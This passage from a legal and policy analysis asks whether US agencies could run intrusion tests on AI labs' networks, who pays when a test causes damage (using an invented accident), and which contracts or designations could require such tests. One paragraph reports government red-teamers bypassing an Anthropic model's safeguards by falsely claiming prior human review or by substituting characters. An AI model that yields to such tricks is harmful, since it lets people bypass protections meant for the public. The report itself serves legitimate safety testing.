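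A military testing service can also reach only a few companies. In 2024 the Coast Guard had four teams with 156 authorized posts in total, and the country has about 3,500 marine terminals. The teams can't take on AI labs as well. One team is based in Alameda, across the bay from San Francisco, where several leading labs have offices. It could test a shipping firm at the Port of Oakland, but its maritime mission would give it no reason to test the network where a lab keeps its model weights.

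### CISA's tests on request

CISA offers a civilian version of the same service. In one case, its red team simulated a real attack on a critical infrastructure organisation at the organisation's request. The request also brought the test within CISA's powers under the Homeland Security Act. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes the test and what the agency learned, without identifying the organisation.

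The case supports putting civilians in charge, because CISA, a civilian agency, tested an important organisation's defences without the NSA or Cyber Command in the lead. It also shows that the government can share lessons from a test without naming the organisation, which an AI lab would want if its own test contributed to public guidance. It doesn't show that CISA's team could imitate the best foreign hackers.

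### The National Guard

The National Guard's position depends on who is giving the orders. A Guard member who is a hacker could work in any of three ways:

- On state active duty, she works for the governor under state law, usually at the state's expense.
- Under Title 32 of the US Code, the governor still commands her, but the federal government pays for duty that federal law allows.
- If the president calls her into federal service under Title 10, she comes under federal command and faces much the same limits as a Cyber Command specialist.

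The Posse Comitatus Act doesn't apply to National Guard members on state active duty or in Title 32 status. The governor of California could therefore send Guard hackers on state active duty to test a lab in San Francisco without relying on section 394 or the other statutes behind Cyber Command. But state law would have to make the test part of the Guard's job, and the state would have to pay for it. The team would also need the lab's permission, since the CFAA's exemption for government agencies doesn't obviously cover soldiers working for a governor.

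The National Guard could be a good compromise if a lab wanted military skills without bringing in a spy agency. It would be less useful if the test was mainly meant to imitate a particular Chinese unit, because the best information about that unit would probably be classified. A Guard team that borrowed the NSA's intelligence or tools would have to follow federal rules on their use, even if its orders came from the governor.

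The military has worked more closely with utilities since Eligible Receiver. In 2019 it was recruiting electric utilities and grid operators to help it find foreign hackers before they could attack, according to *Pentagon to utilities* (Behr, 2019). But a power company can share information about Russian hackers with the military without letting the military break into its control systems.

### AI labs in 2026

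There appears to be no public record of the NSA or Cyber Command conducting an intrusion test of an AI lab. The NSA has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model to test the government's own systems, but that is not a precedent for testing a lab, because the government owned those systems and could give permission for the test.

A year earlier, the Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill would have created a public-private cybersecurity partnership to protect highly capable AI systems, according to GovWin. Akin Gump's summary of the Pentagon provisions in the compromise bill includes security standards for AI that the military buys, but no such partnership. NSPM-11 later called for partnerships with AI companies.

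An agency may have tested a lab in secret. A lab wouldn't want to advertise that government hackers had reached its weights, and the government might classify the results. The lack of a public example is therefore weak evidence that no test has happened. But it means that the NSA can't yet point labs, Congress or a court to a test that went well.

### Contract, statute or consent

Past practice fits the narrower reading of the law best. The legal basis for testing defence contractors is their work for the Pentagon. The Coast Guard and CISA test only companies that ask, but their authority also comes from statutes that make helping those companies part of each agency's job. In McConnell's account, the NSA's work with utilities relied on other agencies' authority.

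The Coast Guard tests private companies under a security law that doesn't spell out the technique, which gives some support to people who think existing law is enough. Its example is also awkward for people who want the military kept out of domestic networks, because its testers wear uniforms but work for a civilian department. For people who want a new law, it suggests that Congress might not need to write a detailed statute on hacking and might only need to give one agency a clear role at AI labs.

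None of these programmes provides a confirmed example of a test of a private company that had no defence contract, carried out without a civilian agency's involvement. If the NSA offered to test an AI lab, the lab's lawyers could ask for such a precedent.

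## Who pays if a test causes damage

An intrusion test can cause damage even when everyone has agreed to it, and the lab can't count on the government to pay. Federal officials have little power to promise compensation, and each law that might provide it covers only some kinds of loss.

### An accident with invented figures

In the second week of the joint team's test, a Cyber Command specialist mistypes a storage address in a script. The test agreement bans changes to the machines that are training the lab's next model, but the script overwrites files there, and the errors spread to every saved copy of the run before anyone notices. The script also wrecks some of the cloud company's servers, and the lab's paid service stops for six hours. The losses, all invented, are as follows:

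- The lab spends $40 million to repeat the training run.
- The lab loses $3 million in profit while its service is down.
- The lab owes its customers $1 million in service credits for the outage.
- The customers lose $5 million of their own business.
- The cloud company spends $2 million replacing servers.

The lab also has a hypothetical insurance policy that pays up to $10 million for damaged data after the lab has paid the first $1 million itself.

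### Who normally bears the loss

A commercial testing firm usually limits what it will pay, often to its fee or its insurance cover, and refuses to pay for lost profits. The lab agrees to keep backups and promises that it has permission from the owner of every system in the test. If an owner sues the firm anyway, the lab pays. The firm normally stays liable for deliberate wrongdoing. If the firm charged $500,000 and capped its liability at that amount, the lab would get back about 1 percent of its own $44 million loss.

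A free government test has no fee on which to base a liability cap, and the agency would probably ask the lab to accept all the risk. By signing a broad waiver, the lab could give up claims it would otherwise have under federal law. Its lawyers could ask for a waiver that doesn't cover negligence or breaches of the agreement.

The waiver wouldn't bind the customers or the cloud company unless they signed it too. They have contracts with the lab but none with the government. The customers' contracts probably limit them to service credits, although a large business may have negotiated better terms. The cloud company's contract probably makes the lab responsible for what people do through its account. The cloud company could therefore bill the lab for the $2 million, and the lab would want the government to reimburse the lab.

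### Why an agency can't promise to cover everything

The Antideficiency Act, section 1341 of Title 31, forbids officials to commit the government to spending more than Congress has provided, or to spending money before Congress provides it unless a law allows it. A promise to cover "all losses from the test" has no upper limit, so nobody could know whether the agency had enough money to keep it. Officials who break the act face discipline, and can face criminal penalties if they break it knowingly and willfully.

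A dispute over prison telephones gives a good idea of what an agency can promise to pay for. The federal Bureau of Prisons wanted a telephone company to provide equipment for monitoring prisoners' calls, and the company wanted the government to cover any resulting claim, including claims of illegal eavesdropping. The Justice Department's *Indemnification Agreements and the Anti-Deficiency Act* (1984) rejected that promise but would have allowed a narrower one, limited to property damage that the government caused. It would have had to set a maximum amount, limit payment to the funds available at the time of the loss, and state that Congress had not promised more.

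By the same reasoning, the NSA might be able to promise the cloud company up to $2 million for damaged servers, if it had money available for that purpose. It couldn't promise to cover the lab against every lawsuit over a tester reading customers' conversations. The Justice Department thought an agency couldn't use a contract to accept more liability for its employees' wrongs than Congress had accepted by statute.

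Officials can also violate the Anti-Deficiency Act by accepting a company's standard terms online. A tester who opens an account with the cloud company may have to agree to cover any claim arising from the account. According to the Justice Department's *The Anti-Deficiency Act Implications of Consent by Government Employees to Online* (2012), nobody can enforce such an open-ended clause against the government. But an official with authority to sign contracts violates the act by accepting it, and the agency must report the violation to the president and Congress.

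A company that relies on an unwritten promise is likely to do worse. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996) concerned Hercules and Thompson, two makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed during the Vietnam War. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, which settled in 1984 for $180 million. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of that and Thompson about $3.1 million. The two companies also spent more than $9 million combined on legal costs, and they asked the government to reimburse them for both the settlement and the legal costs.

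The government had ordered Thompson to make the chemical under the Defense Production Act, dictated the formula and known more about the dangers than Thompson did. Thompson argued that the government had therefore implicitly agreed to cover its losses, but the court rejected this by six votes to two. It reasoned that a contracting officer who knew about the Antideficiency Act wouldn't have made such a promise. It also reasoned that Congress's detailed statutes on when officials may offer an indemnity would be pointless if one could be implied from the circumstances of a contract.

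The Defense Production Act protects companies from liability for obeying its orders, but the court held that this protection was only a defence to a lawsuit and didn't require the government to repay a company that lost or settled one.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the companies should have had a chance to prove their case, because they couldn't have priced in risks that only the government understood. An AI lab could make a similar argument about the NSA's secret hacking tools, but its case would be weaker than Thompson's because the lab had invited the test.

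### A claim for negligence

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, roughly as they could sue a private employer under state law. The lab would first have to send the agency a written claim for a specific sum within two years. It could sue if the agency refused the claim or took more than six months to decide. A judge would hear the case without a jury. If the lab won, the Treasury would pay from the Judgment Fund, a permanent fund for court awards against the government, so the agency wouldn't need to set money aside.

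The biggest obstacle is the exception for discretionary decisions, which protects the government "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), courts first ask whether a law, regulation or policy specified exactly what the employee had to do. If it did, the employee had no discretion and the exception doesn't apply. If the employee had a choice, courts then ask whether it was the kind that involves weighing public policy.

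In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court gave the example of an official who drives carelessly on government business. Driving requires constant choices, but they have nothing to do with policy, so the exception wouldn't protect the government. The mistyped address is a similar mistake. But if the team's leader had decided to use a risky tool on live machines because a realistic test was worth the danger, the government could call that a policy decision. The lab would reply that the test agreement banned the tool, but a court might still have to decide whether a ban in a contract is the kind of binding rule the *Berkovitz* test requires.

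The act also bars claims arising from deceit, misrepresentation or interference with contracts, which could matter in a test that relies on trickery. If a tester posing as a supplier emails an engineer that a server is overheating, and the engineer shuts it down, the government could argue that the lab's claim arises from deceit.

The lab would also have to show that it had lost property. In a 2003 insurance case, a California appeals court held that losing a database wasn't a "direct physical loss" when the computers that stored it were unharmed. The court was interpreting an insurance policy, but government lawyers could use its reasoning against a claim for a ruined training run. The cloud company's wrecked servers would be much easier to classify as property.

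The customers have the hardest claim to win, because they lost only money. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak couldn't recover lost income from the gas company when the leak hadn't injured anyone at their businesses or damaged their property. A federal court applying California law would probably treat the lab's customers the same way. If the specialist had typed the command at Fort Meade, the court would start with Maryland law, including its rules on when to apply another state's law.

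The act covers federal employees but generally not the government's contractors, so if a contractor on the team had run the script, the lab would probably have to sue the contractor. A lab might also struggle to prove negligence if the NSA refused to explain how its tool worked. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians who died when a bomber crashed during a test of secret equipment.

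The specialist herself probably wouldn't have to pay. Under a 1988 law, someone suing over a federal employee's negligence at work can normally sue only the United States. The law makes exceptions for constitutional claims and claims under statutes that allow suits against individuals, so it might not protect her from the kind of CFAA lawsuit that worries Picard.

### A military claim

The Military Claims Act, section 2733 of Title 10, offers a simpler route. It lets the secretary of a military department pay for property damage that service members cause on duty, or that otherwise results from the department's "noncombat activities". If a noncombat activity such as an artillery exercise damages a barn, the owner can be paid without proving that anyone was careless.

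The secretary can pay up to $100,000 and ask the Treasury to pay the rest of a larger claim. But the act doesn't cover claims that an agency can settle under the Federal Tort Claims Act, so the lab might need the act only if the accident was nobody's fault. The secretary's decision is also final, and courts rarely review it.

The act is poorly suited to damage caused by the joint team. The specialist belongs to one of the armed services, which helps the lab's claim, but neither the NSA nor Cyber Command is a military department. If an NSA civilian had made the mistake, the lab would struggle to show that the act covers its claim. Lost profits are also hard to claim under a law about damage to property.

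### A claim for breach of contract

The lab's best claim may depend on the wording of the test agreement. The Tucker Act lets the Court of Federal Claims hear claims based on a contract with the United States. In *Hercules*, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the contract can be written or can arise from what both sides actually agreed, but that a court can't create one just because that would be fair.

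The agreement in the example banned changes to the training machines, so the lab could claim that the government breached it, without having to prove carelessness. The lab might recover the cost of repeating the run and perhaps its lost profits, if both sides could have foreseen them and the agreement didn't exclude them. It might also recover the $2 million it paid the cloud company if it showed that such a payment was a foreseeable result of the breach.

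The Antideficiency Act is less of an obstacle to a promise to leave certain machines alone than to a promise to pay for whatever goes wrong. In its 1984 opinion, the Justice Department described its earlier advice on a national vaccine programme, in which an agency had agreed to pay damages if it failed in its own duties. The agency had assured the department that it could perform those duties within its budget, and the department had concluded that the act didn't require contracting officers to predict every possible cost of a breach.

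The lab should therefore ask the government to accept specific duties, such as working only on listed machines and stopping within five minutes of a phone call, rather than a general promise to pay. It should also check that the official who signs has authority to bind the government. Courts don't always award money when the government breaks an unusual agreement, especially one that isn't a purchase, so the agreement should state that damages are available for a breach.

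The Tucker Act also covers claims that the government has taken private property without compensation. But an accidental loss during an invited test looks more like negligence than a taking, and the lab's consent would weaken the claim further.

### Indemnity for unusual hazards

Congress has made some exceptions to the ban on open-ended promises. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president allow agencies to make contracts outside the usual rules when this would help national defence. Under that power, *Executive Order 10789* (1958), as amended in 1971, lets the Defense Department indemnify contractors for risks that a contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The indemnity can exceed the money Congress has provided.

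The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act*, part of the government's purchasing rules, allows only the head of an agency or military department to approve the indemnity. The contract must define the danger in advance, and the officials who recommend approval must state that the possible liability exceeds the insurance reasonably available. The agency can't use this power if it already has another adequate one. Officials rewrote these rules in 2025, mainly to put them in plainer language, according to Schwabe's *FAR Revisions for Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act*.

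An AI lab might not qualify as a contractor, because it would receive a service rather than supply one. But a government lawyer could point out that the executive order covers "agreements of all kinds" for property, services or research useful to national defence. The lab could agree to provide its network as a place to study attacks on AI, which would fit the research purpose of section 6601.

It would also be unusual to treat a corrupted training run like an accident with nuclear material or rocket fuel. But the military services have used the law for other dangers, including to protect contractors from environmental cleanup costs, according to GAO's *Environmental Cleanup* (1994). A defense secretary who wanted to protect an AI lab could probably defend the decision, but would have to sign it personally or persuade the head of a military department to sign it.

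The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause, *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), covers damage to the contractor's property and third-party claims for injury or property damage. It excludes lost profits, insured losses, and the contractor's insurance deductibles.

A second exception, section 3861 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Research and development contracts*), lets a military department cover property damage and injury from unusually hazardous risks in research contracts. The statute doesn't mention loss of use. The Army could sign such a contract, but the NSA and Cyber Command aren't military departments and would need a department such as the Army to sign for them. The Pentagon's implementing rule, *Indemnification under research and development contracts*, requires each risk to be clearly defined, so a description as broad as "anything that goes wrong with a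 computer" wouldn't be enough.

In the 2026 defence act, Congress added a newer protection to the U.S. Code, section 3864 (*Assumption of Uninsurable Risk on Certain Contracts*). It deals with losses that contractors can't insure when their work is classified, and it covers items that a company is making under a classified, fixed-price defence contract. It wouldn't cover a lab training a model for the public, because the lab wouldn't be making anything under such a contract.

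### The SAFETY Act and the 2015 information-sharing law

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits lawsuits against companies that sell approved anti-terrorism products and services. A testing firm might qualify, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation includes "vulnerability studies" among the services that can count. But the protection applies to lawsuits after an act of terrorism, which by definition must be unlawful, so it wouldn't normally cover an accident during an agreed test. The act could matter if terrorists later attacked a lab that the firm had tested, but it wouldn't pay for a training run damaged by the test itself.

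If Homeland Security could approve the service as anti-terrorism technology under the SAFETY Act, the defense secretary may offer an indemnity only after considering the act and deciding that the indemnity is necessary for military or intelligence work.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which people sometimes mention as a possible liability shield for testing, doesn't protect testers who cause damage or pay anyone for it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the act protects companies that share signs of cyber threats with each other or the government, including from antitrust claims. The act also protects companies that monitor networks for security purposes under its rules. It might therefore help a lab that told CISA about a flaw found in a test.

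The law was still in force on 8 December 2026, but its protections were due to expire on 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. On 8 December, House members introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the law again, according to Matishak (2026) in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*. A lab planning a test for 2027 would need to check whether Congress had passed an extension.

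*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), proposed in June 2026, would have a similar limit. It would give an antitrust exemption to companies and other non-federal organisations that work together on AI security risks, including by testing. This would help two labs that feared an antitrust suit for comparing their defences, but it wouldn't cover damage caused by a test.

### Following the money

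The table shows how the remaining routes would apply to the accident if the lab hasn't waived its claims. The last two columns cover the case where the lab also obtained an indemnity before the test. The lab couldn't collect twice for the same loss.

| Loss | Federal Tort Claims Act | Military Claims Act | Tucker Act | Public Law 85-804 | Section 3861 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, $40 million | Possible, if data counts as property | Possible, if the tort act doesn't apply | Strong, because the agreement banned the change | $29 million | Up to $30 million |
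| Lab's lost profit, $3 million | Uncertain | Unlikely | Possible, if foreseeable and not excluded | Nothing | Nothing |
| Service credits, $1 million | Uncertain | Unlikely | Possible, if foreseeable and not excluded | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Customers' lost business, $5 million | Unlikely | Unlikely | No contract with the government | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Cloud company's servers, $2 million | Strong | Possible, if the tort act doesn't apply | Only through the lab, after it pays | $2 million, if the lab owes it | $2 million, if the lab owes it |

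Under Public Law 85-804, the lab pays the first $1 million of the training loss, its insurer pays the next $10 million, and the government pays the remaining $29 million. Section 3861 excludes what insurance pays but doesn't mention the lab's own share, so a contract might cover that $1 million too. Either indemnity would also cover the cloud company's claim against the lab, because the claim is for damaged property and the lab's policy covers only data.

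Even a generous indemnity would not cover the lab's lost profit, and it probably would not cover most of the customers' $5 million. The lab could recover more of its own losses through its contract claim, but the case might take years, and the lab would have to pay for a new training run in the meantime.

### Should the government promise to pay in advance?

A standing indemnity would cover every approved test on the same terms, so lawyers wouldn't have to negotiate protection each time. The main practical argument for it is that a promise to pay for damaged servers could persuade cloud companies to give government hackers access to their machines. The companies otherwise have little reason to agree, because they share the risk but may not see any of the report.

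It is also arguably fairer for the government to pay, because the country benefits if a lab keeps its weights from a foreign spy service, and the government chooses the testers and knows their tools. Breyer's point about hidden risks applies well here, because a lab can't buy suitable insurance against a tool whose dangers the NSA won't describe.

The best argument against having the government pay is that the lab can often prevent the worst losses cheaply. If it had kept a weekly copy of the training run offline, the accident might have cost $4 million instead of $40 million (again, invented figures). A lab that knew the government would pay might be less careful about backups. The purchasing rules already forbid officials to use Public Law 85-804 in a way that encourages "carelessness and laxity". Testers might also become less careful if the Treasury, rather than their own agency, paid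 for their mistakes.

Taxpayers might also reasonably object to insuring some of the world's most valuable companies. A lab that wants a free test from the country's best hackers can afford some financial risk. Congress would also give up some control over spending if it let officials promise unlimited compensation.

A limited indemnity would answer most of these objections. It could cover property damage to cloud companies and other outsiders up to a fixed amount. The lab would have to keep offline backups and pay a substantial first share of its own losses. An agency could offer part of this now if it had suitable funds and promised no more than those funds could cover, but a broader standing programme would need clear authority from Congress.

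## Whether a contract or designation could reach AI labs

An AI lab that sells nothing to the government can refuse a test without breaking a contract, but a lab with a defence contract has probably already given the Pentagon some rights to inspect its computers. An agency seeking an intrusion test could try to use those rights, a voluntary agreement, or the lab's designation as critical infrastructure, or it could pressure the lab to agree. The main weakness of the contract clauses is that most of them cover systems that hold the government's data, and a lab can keep its model weights on other systems.

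### What defence contracts already allow

Suppose the lab in the running example agrees to adapt its model for the Army, which sends it sensitive but unclassified technical documents. Several clauses in the Pentagon's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), could apply.

DFARS's *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires the lab to protect any of its unclassified systems that hold the documents. If hackers get in, the lab must report the incident within 72 hours, preserve copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and let the Pentagon examine equipment on request. These rights allow the Pentagon to investigate a real break-in, but they don't authorize anyone to stage one.

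Even after a real break-in, the Pentagon's access can be narrow. Under section 393 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, contractors cleared to handle classified information have to provide access only so that the department can find out whether hackers took information created by or for it. If hackers broke into a cleared AI lab and stole both Army documents and the weights of its next commercial model, the department could use section 393 to investigate the loss of the documents but not the loss of the weights.

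Another clause, in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), requires the lab to open its facilities, systems and staff to a security assessment even if nothing has gone wrong. In the most thorough version, officials read documents, talk to staff and have the lab demonstrate that its security plan works as described. The lab then has 14 business days to dispute the findings. The clause's definition of an assessment doesn't include a simulated attack, which would weaken any argument by a government lawyer that access to "systems" includes trying to break into them.

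The Pentagon has recently asked for fewer outside checks on contractors' cybersecurity. The second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme (CMMC), due in November 2026, would have required many more contractors to get a certificate from an independent assessor. In July the Pentagon suspended that phase and told contracting officers to amend contracts that already included the stricter requirements. Its buyers may still ask contractors to assess themselves.

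If the lab runs the model for the Army as an online service, a third clause may apply. DFARS *252.239-7010 Cloud Computing Services* (2023) gives the government access to its data, to the staff involved and to any building where the data is kept. The access is for audits, inspections and "other similar activities, as authorized by law or regulation". An intrusion test might be a similar activity, but a law or regulation would still have to authorize it. The clause's definition of government-related data leaves out algorithms "not uniquely applied to the Government data". That probably excludes a model the lab sells to everyone, though perhaps not a version trained only on the Army's documents.

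A lab might not be bound by the first two clauses, because the Department of War exempts contracts that are solely for off-the-shelf items, meaning ordinary commercial products that the government buys in the same form as other customers. The wording may also differ between contracts. The department rewrote many of its cybersecurity clauses in early 2026 without the usual formal rulemaking, and the law firm MSLaw expects contractors to see a mix of old and new versions until that process is finished, which may take a few years.

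### A right to attack classified clouds

The Pentagon has one contractual right to stage realistic attacks on companies' own infrastructure. Its operational test office, DOT&E, complained in 2021 and again in 2022 that the department was putting highly sensitive data in commercial clouds without being allowed to test those clouds' security independently.

Congress then dealt with the problem in section 1553 of the 2023 defence act. Under that section, the Pentagon must ensure that future contracts for storing or processing its classified data allow "independent, threat-realistic assessments" of the commercial cloud infrastructure, according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act*. An analyst warned that complying could take a massive effort, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA's cloud cyber-testing provision marks another hefty DOD compliance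 lift, analyst says* (2023).

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, the office's account of fiscal year 2023, said that limited access to the companies' infrastructure had still prevented independent testing, although the new law and the department's main cloud contracts both required it. The report also said that the Pentagon's red teams were short of staff and had lost many of their experienced members. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* still listed testing in commercial clouds as a challenge.

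Section 1553 is the best model for a clause about AI labs, because Congress accepted that a company's own infrastructure may need to be tested with a realistic attack and wanted the permission written into the contract. It also suggests that a lab could sign such a clause and still wait years for a team to become available.

### Section 1513 and the model's weights

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), passed in December 2025, requires the defense secretary to write a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires and then make suppliers follow it. The section defines that AI to include its source code, training data and model weights. If the Army buys a model, the security rules could therefore apply to its weights on the lab's own servers, even if those servers have never held an Army document.

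The framework must give priority to the most capable systems. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which the NSA's director may examine for weaknesses. The section covers how well the supplier must protect the AI. It doesn't give any agency the right to check by breaking in, although a supporter of testing could argue that similar protection should include similar examinations. The secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

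The section covers only AI that the Pentagon has acquired, so a model that a lab is still training would probably fall outside it until the Pentagon bought it. Its requirements also depend on rules the Pentagon has to write. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that Congress wants the framework built into DFARS and CMMC. The Pentagon suspended part of CMMC seven months after the act became law. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, is more hopeful. He writes that the Pentagon is determined to remove anything that slows its adoption of AI, but that it and Congress appear to agree on securing the technology.

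### Eight companies on classified networks

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Just Security, the agreements were a step toward running the companies' AI on classified systems, some of them top secret. The Pentagon therefore has relationships with several leading developers in which it could naturally negotiate a testing clause.

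The agreements don't solve the problem of location, because a spy who can't get into a classified network can look for the same weights on the lab's own machines. If the classified network runs in a commercial cloud, section 1553 might also let the Pentagon run test attacks on the cloud company's infrastructure, but it wouldn't cover a separate network where the lab trains its models.

| Provision | What it covers | What the government may do | Does it reach weights on the lab's own network? |
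|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-reporting clause | Unclassified systems holding protected defence information | Examine equipment after a break-in | Only if they share a system with that information |
| Assessment clause | The same systems | Read documents, question staff, watch demonstrations | Only if they share a system with that information |
| Cloud clause | Government data, and the staff and buildings involved | Audit and inspect | Probably not |
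| Section 1553 | Commercial clouds for classified data | Stage realistic attacks | No, unless that network is part of such a cloud |
| Section 1513 | AI the Pentagon acquires, including its weights | Set security requirements | Yes, but without a right to test |

### The missing clause

A clause that combined the wide coverage of section 1513 with the realistic attacks of section 1553 might read like this in plain words:

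> The contractor will let government testers try to break into any systems that store, train or run the model it supplies, and any others an intruder could use to reach those systems, whether or not they hold government data. This includes later models on the same network. Before each test, the government will name the agency that will conduct it and the law that authorizes it. Testing will begin only when both sides have signed a test agreement that lists the systems, dates and methods, and names someone at the contractor who can stop the test at once. The contractor will get written permission from any other company whose systems are on the list. Testers will not keep customers' information. The government will use the results only to help the contractor fix weaknesses and to decide whether the model is secure enough for government use.

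The sentence about naming the law is there because the agency would still need a mission of its own. The Pentagon could cite section 2224 for the servers that run the Army's model if the armed forces really depended on those servers. The sentence about later models is harder to support. The government could say that it expects to buy the next model too, or that an intruder on the training network could tamper with updates to the current one. An auditor might accept the second reason more readily because it concerns something the Army already uses.

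A lab that had agreed to testing in a contract could still refuse to sign a test agreement. The government could treat the refusal as a breach and perhaps end the contract, but government hackers couldn't test the lab's systems without its permission.

The Pentagon would also have to persuade labs to accept the clause. It could negotiate with each of the eight companies separately, which would be quick but might produce eight different versions. To impose one version on every AI supplier, it would normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments. A government promise to pay for damage would need its own wording and legal authority.

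### Voluntary testing agreements

The leading labs already let the government test their models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, access to unreleased models, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes hand over versions with weakened safeguards so that CAISI can look for national security risks.

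The work includes red-teaming of models. In one case, testers got around the safeguards on an Anthropic model by claiming that a human had already done a review, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both problems. Nothing in SecureWorld's account suggests that the agreements let CAISI, or anyone else in government, try to enter a company's network.

The labs and CAISI could add intrusion tests to these agreements, but the arrangement would be fragile. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and White House officials had one of its directors removed four days after he started.

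A cooperative research and development agreement might work better. Under section 3710a of Title 15, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, services and equipment to a joint research project with a company, though it can't give the company money. The work must be consistent with the laboratory's existing mission. The law also protects the company's trade secrets and lets the laboratory withhold some results from the public for up to five years.

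This would suit the limited research that section 6601 of the 2026 defence act may allow, and it would give the lab legal protection for what the NSA's testers learned about its technology.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

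On that account, the companies will hire the auditors themselves, which is close to the private auditing that Brundage and colleagues propose. An auditor might hire a commercial firm to test whether a lab could protect its weights, but it couldn't hire the NSA.

The January standards could matter more than the choice of auditor. If they required a yearly intrusion test by a team with the head start that Gekker and colleagues propose, the public would learn whether commercial testing was good enough before anyone had to settle the NSA's powers. The standards could also let a lab meet the requirement with a government test, which would give labs a reason to invite one.

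### Designation as critical infrastructure

Banerjee and Aarne propose eventually using designation to make testing compulsory. Under current law, a designated company gets help and attention, but agencies gain no authority to enter its network.

The legal definition of critical infrastructure, in section 5195c(e) of Title 42, covers both physical and virtual assets, but it depends on the harm that their "incapacity or destruction" would do. A large data centre that hospitals and banks rely on fits this definition better than the theft of model weights does, because a spy who copies a model leaves the original working. Supporters of designation would have a stronger argument if they stressed sabotage, since the flawed coding model in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario could cause the kind of damage the definition describes.

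Presidents have grouped critical infrastructure into sectors and put a federal department in charge of relations with the companies in each. President Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-22, kept the 16 sectors that President Obama had named in 2013. President Trump ordered a review of that policy in March 2025. None of the sectors is specifically for AI, but a lab could fit within information technology, where Homeland Security is the lead department. A lab with military contracts could also belong to the defence industrial base, which would make the Pentagon its main federal contact on security. That might make cooperation with Cyber Command easier to arrange, but it wouldn't authorize Cyber Command to test the lab.

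Homeland Security also keeps a narrower list, under section 9 of Obama's 2013 Executive Order 13636, of infrastructure where a cyberattack could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The order forbids the department to list "commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". A chatbot that the public uses is almost certainly a consumer service, and a model that businesses buy looks like a commercial product. The government could argue that the data centre where the model runs is neither, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. It would be harder to argue that the lab's weights belong on the list if the product made from them is excluded.

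Companies on the list receive a confidential notice and can ask the government to reconsider. Their staff can get security clearances faster, which would help a lab that wants to see classified warnings about foreign hackers. The order doesn't require them to accept a test. A 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents goes a little further by letting CISA demand information from critical infrastructure companies that fail to report a serious attack, but this power is limited to seeking information after an attack.

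Britain's experience with data centres was similar. The British government designated them as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which promised their operators more government support during emergencies. To impose security duties on them, it introduced a bill in Parliament in November 2025.

Designation could still help slightly. It would strengthen a CISA official's case for testing a lab before other organisations that are waiting, and it might help persuade the Pentagon to lend CISA some specialists. Both depend on the lab asking for help, which it can do without being designated.

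### Inspections under the Defense Production Act

If a lab refuses every invitation, officials might look again at section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the inspection power that Ball and Frazier considered. Like most of the act, section 705 expires unless Congress renews it. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so officials would first have to show that Congress has since extended it.

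They would then have to explain why a break-in counts as an inspection. An inspector normally announces herself and asks to see something, and the company can object. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant when a business refused to let them in. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it held that hotels must have a chance to challenge a demand for their guest records before they are penalized for refusing. A team that secretly entered a lab's network would deny the lab any chance to object. The government could instead announce the inspection and ask to examine the lab's security controls, but that would be much more like the Pentagon's ordinary assessments than an intrusion test.

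The act's power to put defence orders first is no easier to use. The government could place a priority order for a model and include a testing clause in its terms. But the lab could reject that order, because the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier turn down a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, and no lab's regular terms let a customer hack its network.

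### Exclusion from defence work

The Pentagon can also threaten to stop buying from a company. Under section 3252 of Title 10, it can exclude a supplier from work on national security systems if an adversary might use the supplier to sabotage or spy on those systems. SecureWorld reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to loosen its model's restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian".

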